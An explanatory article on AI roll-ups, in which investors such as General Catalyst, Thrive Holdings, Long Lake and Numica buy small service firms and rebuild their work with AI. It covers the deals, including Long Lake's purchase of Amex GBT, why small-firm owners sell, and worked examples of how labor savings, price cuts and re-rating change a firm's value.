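# AI roll-ups: investors who buy service firms and rebuild their work with AI

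## What is an AI roll-up?

An AI roll-up is a company that buys and combines many small service firms in one trade, and expects most of its profit to come from having AI do part of their work. The firms are ordinary ones, such as accounting practices, rental agencies, call centers and IT support companies. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026), a news report of August 4, described a new class of buyers in accounting, property management and customer service. These buyers want a small firm for its client relationships, which they keep while replacing the work behind them with their own AI software. For example, a landlord keeps the same rental agency, but software may now screen the tenants, collect the rent and arrange the repairs.

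### How an ordinary roll-up works

Investors were buying up small firms long before AI. An accounting practice might take in $2 million a year in fees and spend $1.8 million on salaries, rent and other running costs. The remaining $200,000 is its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (the last two are bookkeeping charges that spread the cost of past purchases over several years). EBITDA as a share of revenue is the firm's margin, here 10%. If a buyer pays $1 million for the practice, the ratio of price to yearly EBITDA, called the multiple, is five.

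A roll-up repeats the purchase dozens of times. The buyer picks a trade with many small owners and no dominant company, and sets up a platform company to buy and run the firms. The platform company usually moves payroll, insurance, purchasing and software into one office, so that each practice costs a little less to run. Investors also tend to pay a higher multiple for a large company than for a small one, so a practice can gain value simply by joining, an effect called re-rating. At a multiple of eight, the same $200,000 of EBITDA is worth $1.6 million.

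Roll-ups have produced some very large companies. Waste Management had bought more than 130 garbage haulers by the time it went public in 1971, according to *The Vertical AI Playbook* (Harrison and Segal, 2025), a study from the investment firm Contrary. Brad Jacobs, who has made over 500 acquisitions across eight companies, described the approach as buying businesses at a lower multiple than his company's stock trades at, then improving them. A buyer doesn't have to combine the firms. Constellation Software, for example, owns more than 1,000 small software businesses and lets them run themselves.

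It has also failed badly. Thrasio, founded in 2018, raised over $3 billion in debt and equity to buy brands that sold goods on Amazon, and at its peak it bought more than one a week. Investors valued it at nearly $10 billion in October 2021. Then sales of many of its products fell, interest rates rose, and it filed for bankruptcy in February 2024. Thrasio is relevant to AI roll-ups because its backers included venture capital funds, which buy minority stakes in young companies that may grow very fast. Like investors in AI roll-ups, these funds expected central technology to improve the small businesses the company bought.

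### What AI changes

After an ordinary roll-up, the accountants prepare tax returns much as they did before, and the buyer saves on office overhead. An AI roll-up aims to cut the larger cost, the accountants' hours. Marc Bhargava, a managing director at the US venture firm General Catalyst, said in *The Revolution in Services*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that service firms have typically run at margins of 5 to 10%. He said they could in some cases reach 30 to 40% if AI automated half or more of the work. At 30%, the imaginary practice would earn $600,000 on the same fees.

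In an AI roll-up, the software also comes before the acquisitions. Bhargava's team looked at 70 kinds of service business and chose 10 in which it judged that AI could already do at least 30% of the tasks. It then pairs founders who know AI with people who know the trade and have bought companies before. They write the software, try it on a few customers, and buy firms only once it works. Crescendo, General Catalyst's call center company, had 10 to 15 clients before it looked for a call center to buy. Harrison and Segal report that Slow Ventures, another venture firm that backs roll-ups, also advises founders to wait until the product is good before paying for an acquisition, which it sees as a way of reaching customers. A buyer who acquires an accounting practice before the software works owns an ordinary practice with an ordinary margin, and has probably paid too much for it.

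How much of the work AI takes over is unclear. PYMNTS described a bet that AI "replaces the work itself", but Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bhargava, called the changes so far pragmatic, even mundane. Teams follow employees through the day, list what they do hour by hour, and add AI to the tasks that suit it. When the manager of a homeowners' association needs slides for a board meeting, they still ask for them by email, but an AI agent now writes the first draft.

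There is no clean line between AI roll-ups and ordinary ones. The accounting firm UHY took money from the investment firm Summit Partners and has been buying smaller practices quickly. It is also putting some of that capital into AI, according to *How accounting firm UHY is building a Big Four rival* (Lugo, 2026). Almost any buyer of accounting firms in 2026 could say something similar. An AI roll-up differs because the purchase makes little sense to its investors unless the AI works.

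### Four ways to profit from AI in a trade

Someone who believes that AI can do much of an accountant's work could buy an accounting practice, but the more familiar course is to sell software to practices. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, had over 300 legal clients and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2025, according to Harrison and Segal. Selling software takes less capital than buying firms, and a good product can spread quickly. But the customer has to do the difficult work of retraining staff, handling exceptions and changing how the work runs. Minna Song, chief executive of EliseAI, which sells AI to property managers, has said that customers commonly add the new tool to their old routines without changing them. Competing vendors also pitch much the same benefits to the same firms.

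Some companies charge a fee to send engineers into a customer's business to do the difficult work. The data company Palantir built its business this way. The consulting firm Accenture had $5.9 billion in AI bookings as of August 2025, Contrary Research reported. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have also entered this business. OpenAI set up a venture called DeployCo with the investment firms TPG and Bain Capital, and Anthropic set up Ode with Blackstone. The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* (2026) compared both ventures with Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT firms outright. DeployCo and Ode bill clients for their work, whereas Thrive owns the firms and keeps the margin.

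A founder can also start a new firm and have AI do much of the work from the first day. In 2025, the startup investor Y Combinator suggested that instead of selling an AI agent to law firms, founders open their own law firm, staff it with agents and compete with existing firms. OffDeal, founded in 2023, is an investment bank of this kind, where teams of two bankers use AI to find buyers and draft pitches. A new firm doesn't have to change established ways of working or earn back a purchase price, but it starts without clients and, in some trades, without a license. A reputation can be even harder to get. Harrison and Segal point to Atrium, a legal startup that did well with routine, high-volume work but found that high-stakes work depended on attracting and keeping the best lawyers.

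Buying an existing firm brings clients, staff and licenses at once, but the buyer has to pay for them and then run a service business every day, which few software founders have done. Multiplier began in 2022 with AI software for tax firms, then decided to buy firms and use the software itself. The first firm it bought, a 12-person practice called Citrine International Tax, doubled its margin, according to Harrison and Segal.

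Some investors use more than one of these approaches. General Catalyst, the most active backer of AI roll-ups, also launched Percepta, which places engineers and researchers inside client companies (HLTH, *General Catalyst Launches Percepta to Drive AI Transformation Across Enterprises*, 2025). OpenAI built DeployCo and also owns part of Thrive Holdings.

### Why buy the firm?

Roll-up investors complain most that small service firms are slow to buy software. Metropolis, a Los Angeles company whose camera system reads license plates and charges drivers as they leave, first tried to sell the system to parking operators, but they worked under long contracts and were slow to decide. In 2022 Metropolis instead bought an operator with about 600 garages, and in October 2023 it raised $1.7 billion in debt and equity to buy the largest operator in North America. Bhargava describes accounting, law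 and IT support similarly, as fields whose firms are scattered across the country and spend very little of their budgets on software.

Some firms have good reason to hesitate before buying AI software. Labenz raised the case of a law firm that bills by the hour. If software halves the hours, it also halves the bill, so the firm would be paying for a tool that shrinks its revenue. An owner who controls both the software and the firm can change how the firm charges.

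Buying a firm also brings in its clients and data. Bhargava describes buying a "client list" and using the firm's records and daily corrections to improve the AI. An owner can watch the whole job from start to finish and try a change the same week, while a software vendor may see only what its customers agree to share. Joshua Kushner, who founded Thrive Capital and Thrive Holdings, made a related point in OpenAI's announcement of its partnership with Thrive. Kushner said that technology used to transform industries from the outside in, and that AI will do it "from the inside out", in the hands of the people who practice the trade.

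The main attraction of owning a service firm is keeping everything AI saves it. A vendor whose software saves a practice $400,000 a year can charge only part of that, or the practice has no reason to buy. An owner keeps all of it, at least until competitors force prices down. General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (August 2025) argued that clients want outcomes and do not care which product delivers them. Service businesses sell over $6 trillion of these outcomes a year in the US sectors it counted, compared with $370 billion for software. Software licenses helped employees with their work without changing it much. General Catalyst concluded that now that AI can do some of the work, the builders of the technology capture more value by owning the business that delivers it.

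Software investors have long used a "Rule of 40", under which a healthy company's yearly growth and profit margin, in percentage points, add up to at least 40. General Catalyst proposed a "Rule of 60" as a target for AI roll-ups, with growth of 10 to 20% and margins that often aim at 30 to 40%. Those ranges add up to between 40 and 60, so a company would meet the new rule only at the top of both. The growth figure also includes revenue from acquired businesses. General Catalyst had committed billions of dollars to the idea when it wrote the essay, which is better evidence of what the buyers hope for than of what they have achieved.

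Labenz is enthusiastic about the strategy but doubts that buying firms will remain the best approach for long. Labenz estimates that perhaps a fifth of local service firms have the leadership and adaptability to be worth acquiring. It may be cheaper to win clients from the rest than to buy those firms. If so, the roll-up is a way to get started, and its advantage over a new AI-based firm shrinks as clients become more willing to switch.

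### How the idea spread

General Catalyst wrote in August 2025 that it had pursued the model for more than three years, which would put the start before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its first public moves began in October 2023, when it announced HATCo, a company formed to buy and modernize a hospital system. HATCo was more a forerunner than a roll-up, since its target was one large organization, Summa Health in Ohio. Harrison and Segal date the purchase to January 2024, but HLTH reported the closing of the $485 million deal only in October 2025. Crescendo, which General Catalyst started in January 2024, fits the definition better. It bought its first call center company in October 2024.

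General Catalyst set aside $1.5 billion of the about $8 billion it raised for its "creation" strategy, under which it starts AI roll-ups, its chief executive said in Fortune's *General Catalyst's Hemant Taneja on AI, LPs, and raising around $8 billion* (2024). Other venture firms joined in 2025. By June, the AI roll-up had "officially gone mainstream", with half a dozen leading firms behind such efforts, according to Renbarger's *AI Roll-Up Deals Accelerate as Top VC Firms Edge Towards Private Equity* (2025). Until then, private equity funds had done most of this kind of buying. These funds buy controlling stakes in companies, usually partly with borrowed money, and sell them later. By December, General Catalyst had helped create at least ten AI roll-ups and the large venture firm Lightspeed had entered, according to Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by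 Storm*. A few startups were by then planning to buy firms in unrelated trades. In November 2026, 星島日報's *AI公司盯上傳統生意* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, put the number of AI companies worldwide that had made such purchases at 32.

### Do the buyers cut costs or resell?

PYMNTS also reported that, unlike traditional acquirers, these buyers do not purchase small firms to cut costs or resell them quickly. Bhargava likewise called the strategy less of "a cost cutting game" and expects the same staff to serve two or three times as many clients. Sourcery's *Josh Kushner on Building Thrive* quotes Kushner as wanting to hold Thrive's firms "in perpetuity".

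Others describe the same deals differently. The Information reported that the new companies use AI "to keep costs down". In *Silicon Valley's Most Dangerous Startup*, South Park Commons, which backs founders at the earliest stage, recommended buying old businesses and stripping out "operational bloat". General Catalyst talks of patient capital but also mentions an eventual stock market listing for some of its companies.

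A firm can triple its margin only by cutting costs or by growing revenue much faster than costs. Growth on that scale requires many new clients, or clients who will pay for much more work. Bhargava believes accounting has such clients, because a shortage of accountants forces good firms to turn business away. Labenz, as a customer, wants as little accounting as the law and the board will allow, and would rather pay less for it. Readers can test the buyers' claim against the acquired firms' later record on staffing, prices and resale.

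## Who is buying, who is selling, and on what terms?

Buyers in 2026 ranged from a New York startup with seven accounting practices to a holding company that investors valued at $12 billion. Some sellers were accountants who had run a small office for decades and wanted to stop. Others were the shareholders of a listed travel company with 27,000 employees.

### The large buyers

General Catalyst mostly buys through companies it helped start or has funded. In 2024 it set aside $1.5 billion to create such companies, which can spend far more by borrowing and bringing in other investors. Long Lake, which General Catalyst backs, agreed in May 2026 to pay $6.3 billion for a single business.

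Long Lake Management was founded in 2023. It buys or takes stakes in established service companies and then installs its own AI platform, Nexus, according to *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA*, an article in the French travel trade publication TourMaG. Long Lake says it has acquired or formed partnerships with dozens of companies, which doesn't make clear how many it owns. Its investors include General Catalyst, Alpha Wave, Elad Gil, D1 and Thrive.

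Thrive Capital also has its own buyer, Thrive Holdings, which Joshua Kushner spun out of the venture firm in 2025 with about $1 billion from its existing institutional backers. Thrive Holdings raised more than $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in August 2026, The Next Web reported. SoftBank, D1 Capital Partners and Altimeter Capital led the round, which was the company's first to include outside investors, according to The Information.

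The round brought Thrive Holdings' total funding to over $3 billion, so investors valued the company at roughly four times what it had raised. Thrive may also have borrowed to buy some of its firms, but a gap that wide still suggests that investors were paying mainly for the earnings growth they expect from AI.

By then Thrive Holdings owned more than 70 businesses. Over 50 were accounting firms in a platform company called Current, and about 20 were IT support companies in another called Shield. Some of the new money will go to a third platform company focused on regulatory work for physical assets such as data centers, factories and power plants. That work includes permits, inspections, technical documents and compliance records. Anuj Mehndiratta, a founding member of Thrive Holdings, said AI would not replace field work, local judgment or professional sign-off.

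The Next Web doubted that the approach will carry over to permits. Thrive can change how its own accountants work, but it does not employ the officials who grant permits. Still, a firm that prepares better applications could win clients from competitors even if officials take just as long to decide.

### Crete and Current are one company

Thrive's accounting business, Crete Professionals Alliance, announced on June 2, 2026 that it had changed its name to Current. Inside Public Accounting's *Current Rebrands From Crete Professionals Alliance* (2026) also reported the change. PYMNTS treated Crete and Current as separate companies in its August 2026 report, but they should be counted as one AI roll-up. Reuters' *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up* (June 2025) reported, citing executives, that the company planned to spend over $500 million on US accounting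 firms within two years.

Current's size is harder to establish. In its June announcement, Current reported almost 30 firms, over 2,000 employees and more than $500 million in annual revenue. The average firm would then be a substantial regional practice, with about 70 employees and $17 million in annual revenue. Two weeks later Current reported more than 30 firms. The August figure was more than 50 firms, but the number of professionals was still "over 2,000".

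The firms that joined over the summer may have been very small. Thrive may also count separately some practices that Current had treated as parts of a larger firm. The Next Web gave the August figures without explaining the jump, so the number of firms is a poor guide to how fast Current is growing, and revenue would be a better one.

### OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings

OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025, apparently in exchange for staff and research instead of cash. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) reported that OpenAI would embed teams in Thrive's companies, starting with accounting and IT services. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI employees would work inside the firms, and mentioned no payment. Engineers and researchers from Thrive and OpenAI have worked with accountants at Current on software for preparing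 tax returns.

Bloomberg called the deal circular because Thrive Capital is one of OpenAI's largest investors. OpenAI now owns part of Thrive Holdings, which came out of Thrive Capital. The August round added another circular tie when SoftBank, also one of OpenAI's largest investors, bought a share of Thrive Holdings.

Critics worry that such deals make it harder to tell what the products and companies involved are worth. If an independent accounting practice compares several AI products and pays for OpenAI's, the sale is some evidence that the product is worth its price. The sale is weaker evidence if the practice belongs to a company that OpenAI partly owns and OpenAI's engineers work on site. The $12 billion valuation is weaker evidence for a similar reason. The Information described the new investors as including some of the biggest backers of OpenAI and its rivals, and those other investments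 benefit if AI appears to be transforming ordinary businesses.

The arrangement also concentrates risk. If OpenAI ran into trouble, Thrive Capital and SoftBank would lose money on their OpenAI shares, and Thrive Holdings could lose the engineers who set it apart from other buyers.

But most of Current's revenue of $500 million or more comes from outside the loop, from businesses and individuals who pay for accounting and have no reason to care how OpenAI's shares perform. The stake may also make OpenAI a better partner, because it profits only if its tools work in an ordinary office, while a software vendor with a signed contract gets paid whether or not its tools work, at least until renewal.

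OpenAI's other route into service businesses, DeployCo, is a joint venture worth $10 billion, according to The Next Web. A client of DeployCo or of Anthropic's Ode keeps the savings left after the fee and can hire someone else if the project disappoints. Thrive has to buy the firm first, so it stands to make more if the work goes well, but it still owns the firm if the work turns out to be hard to automate.

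### Smaller buyers

Numica, based in New York, buys accounting practices from owners who are ready to retire. It launched in June 2025 and by November 5, 2026, had bought seven practices with about 6,000 clients in five states, according to *Meet the AI company retiring your CPA* (Gioino, 2026). The clients include restaurants, trucking companies and health care practices. On November 5, Numica announced $21 million in equity and debt from Roosh X, the investment arm of a Ukrainian technology group, and Flashpoint, a London investment firm. Numica's co-founder and chief executive, Slava Orekoff, said most of the money would go toward buying more firms.

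AIAI Holdings listed on the stock market in 2026 with six businesses and is looking for larger companies that earn at least $10 million a year in EBITDA, Mergers & Acquisitions' *A New Kind of Serial Acquirer* (2026) reported. The magazine compared it to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, with AI added. AIAI also promises to keep the businesses it buys permanently. If it follows Berkshire in buying unrelated businesses, it is closer to a holding company than to a roll-up. Beacon, another AI roll-up, has raised $225 million, more than ten times Numica's latest round.

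Eudia, a US legal AI company, increased its annual recurring revenue from $2 million in early 2025 to more than $20 million that December, after buying two legal service businesses, according to 星島日報. Some of the increase presumably came with those businesses, but the newspaper, which described it as tenfold growth, doesn't separate acquired revenue from new sales.

The count of 32 AI companies appeared in the same article, which calls it incomplete and doesn't name who compiled it, so it can't be traced further. Nine of the companies were in accounting and tax, five in law, and three each in insurance, customer service and property management. The article doesn't assign the remaining nine to a trade. It also counts companies that "acquired or directly operate" service businesses, which could include startups that opened their own law firm or agency without buying one. The number of buyers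 may be below 32, or above it if the tally missed many. The count is more useful for showing that accounting was the most common trade.

### The purchase of Amex GBT

American Express Global Business Travel, or Amex GBT, books and manages business trips for other companies. It had 27,000 full-time employees and $36.3 billion in sales in 2025, according to Travel Weekly's *American Express Global Business Travel*. Most of that money passes through to airlines and hotels. Centre for Aviation's *Long Lake to acquire American Express Global Business Travel* (2026) reported that Amex GBT's own revenue was $2.7 billion and its net profit $111 million, or about 4% of revenue. AI roll-ups look for a similar combination of low profit margins and many employees in much smaller firms. In September 2025, Amex GBT itself completed a $540 million purchase of CWT, another business travel agency.

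American Express spun off Amex GBT in 2014 as an equal partnership with Certares, an investment firm that paid $900 million to join, according to Business Travel News. American Express still held about 30% after the business listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Ken Chenault, who once ran American Express, now chairs General Catalyst, Long Lake's best-known backer.

Because the seller and buyer had such close ties, other shareholders had reason to ask whether anyone else could have bid. The company approached 64 possible buyers and held several rounds of bidding, according to Quartr's *Global Business Travel Group (GBTG) Proxy filing summary* (2026), which summarizes the document sent to shareholders before the vote. According to the deal announcement carried by Exhibitor, a special committee allowed Long Lake to ask certain large shareholders whether they wanted to keep part of their investment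 under the new owner.

Long Lake and Amex GBT signed the agreement on May 2, 2026 and announced it two days later. Long Lake offered $9.50 a share in cash, 60% above the previous closing price, according to Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026). TourMaG's figure of 65.1% is the premium over the average price for 30 days. S&P Global (2026) reported that the shares closed at $9.34 on the day of the announcement. A price so close to the offer meant investors expected the sale to go through.

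At $9.50 each, the 522 million shares entitled to vote were worth about $5 billion. The rest of the $6.3 billion presumably reflects Amex GBT's debt. Shareholders received about 45 times the company's net profit for 2025, a high price for a travel agency. That ratio isn't comparable with a multiple of EBITDA, because net profit is the smaller figure. Earnings may also have been about to rise, since revenue grew 35% in the first quarter of 2026, to $840 million, after CWT joined.

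Long Lake's existing investors and Koch Equity Development supplied the equity, and Long Lake borrowed the rest. ValueTheMarkets' *Long Lake Management Acquires American Express Global Business Travel for $6.3 Billion* (2026), a post on a retail investing site, put the borrowing at about $2.5 billion, with JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi and MUFG arranging it. If that figure is right, equity investors put up most of the price.

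Part of the debt is better documented. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm that worked on the financing, announced that a Long Lake subsidiary had offered $1 billion of secured notes, due in 2033, at 7.625% interest. Interest on those notes alone is about $76 million a year. The credit rating agencies Fitch and S&P warned that they might downgrade Amex GBT because it could carry more debt under Long Lake than it had as a public company.

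Shareholders approved the sale on August 3 by 495,937,250 votes to 74,615, according to Global Business Travel Group's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Approval was almost certain before the vote, because holders of 69% of the shares, including American Express, Expedia and the Qatar Investment Authority, already supported the sale, ValueTheMarkets reported. The votes in favor came to about 95% of all shares, so holders of most of the remaining shares also backed it. A separate, non-binding vote on payments to executives drew more opposition, with 21 million shares against.

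American Express (2026) expected to receive about $1.5 billion for its stake and to record a pre-tax gain of about $975 million. It left its brand license with Amex GBT unchanged, so business travelers still see the American Express name. Clients of a small accounting practice may likewise still see the old name after a sale.

TourMaG reported the completion of the sale and the company's delisting on October 1, 2026. Long Lake, the new owner, soon replaced the chief executive. On October 6, Amex GBT promoted its president, Drew Crawley, to the job, and Paul Abbott, who had held it, joined Long Lake as an operating partner, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Drew Crawley nommé CEO d'Amex GBT, Paul Abbott rejoint Long Lake* (2026). The company described the handover as planned, but Business Travel News had reported in May that Abbott would continue to lead the business.

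Long Lake also plans to place its AI engineers in Amex GBT's teams. In Travel Weekly's *Amex GBT says Long Lake deal will accelerate AI progress*, Abbott had partly explained the sale by arguing that a travel company needs AI capabilities as well as a booking platform, customer relationships and data. He expected the results to include AI-assisted travel advisers and tools for staff. Efficiency gains may come early, but executives and analysts expected the full transformation to take years, according to Hospitality Today's *Long Lake’s transformation plan for Amex GBT will take years* (2026).

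The deal is an AI roll-up only in a loose sense. Long Lake bought one large company and took it off the stock market partly with borrowed money, as private equity funds have done for decades. The deal resembles the purchase of small accounting firms in its plan for what happens afterward.

### Why small-firm owners sell

American Express and the other shareholders of Amex GBT got far more than the market price. The owner of a small practice often has more personal reasons to sell. Orekoff told Gioino that most of the accountants he meets still like seeing clients but no longer want to run a business. They have to deal with broken servers, unpaid vendor bills and hiring problems, and some have done so for 25 or 35 years.

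An owner in that position would traditionally sell to a younger partner or a nearby practice, but younger accountants are getting scarcer. Gioino cites figures from the American Institute of CPAs (certified public accountants, who hold state licenses) showing that US students earned 55,152 bachelor's and master's degrees in accounting in the 2023–24 school year, 6.6% fewer than a year earlier. A regional firm where Numica's head of operations used to work once drew about 150 interns a year from one state university, and now gets fewer than 60.

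The internship story concerns a single firm. The national figures are better evidence of a shortage, but more of new hires than of successors, because a new graduate is many years from buying a practice. An owner who wants to retire in 2026 needs a successor who is perhaps 40, so the supply of successors depends more on how many people entered the profession 15 or 20 years ago and stayed. The drop in degrees will make it harder to staff the practice after the sale, which is one reason a buyer would want software to do more of the work.

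Orekoff also says that baby boomers own roughly half of the country's 87,000 small accounting firms and will retire within five to seven years. That would put more than 43,000 practices on the market or out of business by about 2033. Gioino attributes the estimate to Orekoff alone. Numica raises money to buy such firms, so it benefits if investors believe the supply is vast. Owners may also accept a lower price if they expect thousands of others to sell at the same time.

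It is easy to believe that many baby boomers who own accounting firms will have retired in seven years. The youngest boomers were born in 1964, so by then they will all be in their late sixties or older, although owners can keep working part-time for as long as clients want them. The claim that boomers own half of the firms is doubtful. A count of accounting graduates can't confirm it, so until someone surveys owners' ages, the figure is best read as a buyer's estimate.

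Deals for accounting firms increased 26% in 2025 and kept climbing in 2026, according to Cohn (2026), in *Accounting firm M&A on the rise*. Cohn points to private equity, which suggests that eager buyers account for much of the increase, though a wave of retirements could also produce one. With more buyers, owners should have more offers to compare, including some from funds with no particular plan for AI.

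### What buyers look for

Thrive looks for markets that are large, fragmented, essential to customers and complex to operate in. A fragmented market has many small firms, so there is always another one to buy. Customers are slow to drop a service they can't do without. Complexity leaves more routine work for software to take over and makes it harder for a newcomer to compete.

Accounting fits these criteria well. Orekoff describes the trade as "about thousands of small things that need to be done", and accountants have documented most of them. An AI system needs that kind of record to learn what a correct result looks like.

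The buyers also want firms of different sizes. The imaginary accounting practice with $200,000 of EBITDA would be too small for AIAI, whose minimum is 50 times that. It could suit Numica, which buys small offices from retiring owners. Current buys firms large enough to have managers who can run them without the founder, and it presents itself as a home for owners who want to stay and grow.

Numica finds some of its targets with AI software that checks what brokers and websites are offering for sale. When a practice comes up, Numica knows about it in five minutes or less, according to Orekoff, though this speed helps only if other buyers are watching the same places. Numica now gets more of its deals through referrals from accountants who have already sold to it. Those sellers may well be pleased, but none of them has held a stake in Numica's experiment for more than about 17 months.

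### Price, retained stakes and handover

The price of a small practice seldom becomes public. Amex GBT had to publish its terms because it was a listed company, but Current and Numica buy privately. Outsiders can therefore see how much these buyers have raised, but not whether they are overpaying for each firm.

Current says its partner firms retain equity, their local brand and control of their leadership. The Next Web describes Thrive as buying firms outright, which seems to contradict this. The Information says Thrive Holdings buys controlling stakes, which fits both accounts better. Under that arrangement, the former owners would keep a minority share and continue to manage the office, while Thrive would have the final say on large decisions. Current's announcement gives no percentages, so it is unclear how much equity former owners keep.

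A retained share gives the old owner a reason to keep clients happy and cooperate with new software. It can also bring a second payment, because in an ordinary private equity deal the fund sells the company after some years and the minority owners sell alongside it. Steve Stagner, Current's chief executive, criticizes that model as "cost extraction on a deadline" and says Current's own holding period is "effectively forever". That may reassure employees, but an owner with a minority share in a firm that no one plans to sell needs another way to get paid, such as yearly dividends or a promise that Current will buy the share at retirement. The announcement mentions neither, so an owner considering such an offer has reason to ask for the payment terms in writing.

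Numica's terms suit owners who want to leave. It takes over billing, hiring and technical systems on the first day, and the staff accountants stay with their clients. The owner can keep working part-time with the oldest clients for up to four years, and Orekoff says most do. The change upset clients less than he had expected, and some congratulated the owners who sold.

A long handover also protects the buyer. Clients who have trusted the same accountant for 30 years could leave when that person does, and Numica would lose much of what it paid for. The handover gives them time to get used to the accountants who will replace the owner. Numica has existed for less than half of its longest transition period, so it doesn't yet know how many clients will stay once the owner has fully retired.

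## How is the investment meant to make money?

A buyer who keeps the clients still has to earn back the price of the firm. AI can reduce the labor that each job takes, or let the same staff serve more clients. Investors may also pay a higher multiple for the combined company than the buyer paid for each firm, which is re-rating. And the cash that the firms earn each year can pay for more firms. A simple formula connects these four sources of gain:

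value = revenue × margin × multiple

A firm's value is its yearly revenue times its EBITDA margin times the multiple of EBITDA at which it is valued. Cheaper labor raises the margin. New clients raise revenue, and they also raise the margin if the firm hires no one to serve them. Re-rating raises the multiple. Each further purchase adds revenue, and the buyer can try to improve the new firm in the same way. Because the three factors are multiplied, a 10% rise in each makes a firm about 33% more valuable.

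### A firm bought for $12 million

An imaginary firm has $10 million in yearly revenue. It spends $6 million on labor and $2 million on everything else, which leaves EBITDA of $2 million, a margin of 20%. A roll-up buys it for $12 million, or six times EBITDA.

The new owner's AI software then saves 30% of the time spent on half the labor. That half costs $3 million a year, so the saved time is worth $0.9 million. The software costs $0.3 million a year to run. If payroll falls by the full $0.9 million, EBITDA rises to $2.6 million and the margin to 26%. At the same multiple of six, the firm is worth $15.6 million, which is $3.6 million more than the buyer paid.

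The 30% is close to the saving Thrive Holdings reports. According to The Next Web, the company says its software cut the time needed to prepare a tax return by over 30%, though the figure is unaudited. The example applies the saving to only half the labor because accountants do much besides preparing returns.

The example may still overstate payroll, which it sets at 75% of costs. QuantFi's *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups*, an analysis by a company that runs finance departments for other businesses, puts labor at 55 to 65% of a service firm's costs. With labor in that range, the same software would save about $0.7 million.

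The running cost of the software matters less. In the example, the saved labor is worth three times what the software costs. Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, usually tells people to expect ten times, which would raise EBITDA from $2.6 million to $2.8 million. But the example leaves out the cost of building and installing the software, which comes before any savings. Bhargava said that General Catalyst's companies start by adding costs for engineers and software subscriptions at the firms they buy.

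### When saved hours become money

The firm gains the $0.9 million only if payroll falls. If the software works as planned but everyone stays and no new work comes in, the staff have easier days, but the firm pays the same $6 million in wages plus $0.3 million for software. EBITDA drops to $1.7 million, and at a multiple of six the firm is worth $10.2 million, which is $1.8 million less than the buyer paid.

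Payroll is also hard to cut in small pieces. Saving 30% of the time on half the work frees 15% of the firm's hours, or about six hours of each employee's 40-hour week. To turn those hours into savings, the firm has to move work around until fewer people can do it, then lay some off or leave jobs empty when people quit. Loizos (2025), in *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*, wrote that a firm that cuts staff has fewer people to catch the AI's mistakes, while a firm that keeps them to fix those mistakes may never see the higher margin.

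The firm could instead sell the freed hours to clients. Its existing work now takes 85% of its staff's time, so the same people could handle about 18% more work. Revenue would rise to $11.8 million. If software and other costs grew at the same rate, EBITDA would reach $3.1 million and the firm would be worth $18.4 million at the old multiple. Selling the hours earns more than cutting them because clients pay $10 million for work that costs the firm $6 million in labor.

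Bhargava prefers this route, which depends on finding the clients. Dwelly, a British company that buys rental agencies, says that one property manager can now oversee more than 300 units, up from about 100, PYMNTS reported. But a manager who could oversee 300 units and has only 100 earns Dwelly nothing extra. A roll-up can fill the spare hours by buying another agency. That agency brings its own managers, so the margin improves only if the combined company employs fewer people per unit.

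### What a price cut does

If the firm cuts its payroll as planned but then has to lower its prices by 10%, revenue falls to $9 million while costs stay at $7.4 million. EBITDA is then $1.6 million. At a multiple of six, the firm is worth $9.6 million, so the buyer has lost $2.4 million even though the software works.

A price cut comes entirely out of profit, so in the example a 6% cut is enough to cancel everything the AI saved. Bhargava expects to avoid this by charging clients about the same as before and doing more for them. Competitors with similar software could make that difficult. The consulting firm BCG's 2026 Global Investor Survey found that investors expect AI to raise profits across most sectors, without necessarily determining which companies win.

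Thin margins make both outcomes more extreme, so service firms with low margins are attractive but risky targets. A second firm with the same revenue and payroll but a 10% margin would have an EBITDA of $1 million and cost $6 million at a multiple of six. The same AI saving would raise its EBITDA by 60%, compared with 30% at the first firm. But if it also cut prices by 10%, its EBITDA would fall to $0.6 million and it would lose 40% of its value, compared with 20% at the first firm.

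### How much of the gain is re-rating?

So far the multiple has stayed at six. Now suppose the firm has become part of a much larger company that investors value at ten times EBITDA. The table applies both multiples to the firm the buyer acquired for $12 million.

| What happens after the purchase | Revenue | EBITDA | Value at 6 times | Value at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $10.0m | $2.0m | $12.0m | $20.0m |
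| AI saves time and payroll falls | $10.0m | $2.6m | $15.6m | $26.0m |
| AI saves time and the firm sells the hours | $11.8m | $3.1m | $18.4m | $30.6m |
| AI saves time but payroll and sales stay the same | $10.0m | $1.7m | $10.2m | $17.0m |
| Payroll falls, then prices drop by 10% | $9.0m | $1.6m | $9.6m | $16.0m |

If payroll falls and the multiple rises from six to ten, the firm is worth $26 million and the buyer has gained $14 million. Re-rating alone would have produced $8 million of this gain, and the AI savings alone, valued at the old multiple, would have produced $3.6 million. The remaining $2.4 million requires both, because it comes from valuing the extra EBITDA at ten instead of six. Re-rating therefore accounts for 57% of the gain, or 74% if the shared part is included.

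At a multiple of ten, the business is worth more than $12 million in every row of the table, including the two in which the AI plan lost money. A roll-up's rising valuation is therefore weak evidence that its AI works. Comparing the acquired firms' EBITDA with what they earned before the purchase gives much better evidence.

Even without AI, re-rating has made a lot of money for people who buy small companies. Lazier, Thomas and Wasserstein studied search funds, in which investors back someone to find, buy and run a small company. Their data covered $4 billion of successfully sold companies, according to *The Secret to Making Money in ETA*, an investor's commentary on the study. The newsletter Buy and Build Europe reported that about 80% of the increase in value across 59 of these investments came from higher multiples. Revenue more than doubled on average, but margins fell from about 25%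 to 19%, so EBITDA grew by only about 60%. Nearly nine in ten companies sold at a higher multiple than their buyers paid, but only about three in ten had raised their margin.

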